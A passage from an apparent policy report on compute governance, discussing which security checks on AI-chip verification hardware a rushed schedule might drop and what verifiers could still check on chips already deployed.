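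### What a hurried schedule would cut

Aarne and Petrie write that chip companies often compromise on security testing to release products before their competitors. A treaty signed in a crisis, or a law with a one-year deadline, could add to the time pressure.

A company in a hurry would probably keep the quick checks. Comparing a new public key with a list takes a fraction of a second, and a factory can restart a test chip 1,000 times in a day or so. The company would be more likely to drop the independent design review, the tests at extreme temperatures and the negotiations over who contributes randomness. Adding spare fuses means changing the chip's design. If reviewers find a fault in the silicon, the maker may need months to produce a corrected version, so a company with a fixed launch date has a reason to avoid a thorough review.

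It is too late to take most of these steps for chips already in data centres, but the verifier could still compare their public keys, test their signatures and ask the maker for its factory records. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that even a small number of trustworthy prototypes could be useful, for example to run tests of AI models that other countries can verify. If time is short, the parties could give a few thousand monitoring devices the full review and use inspectors for the millions of chips that never had that review.
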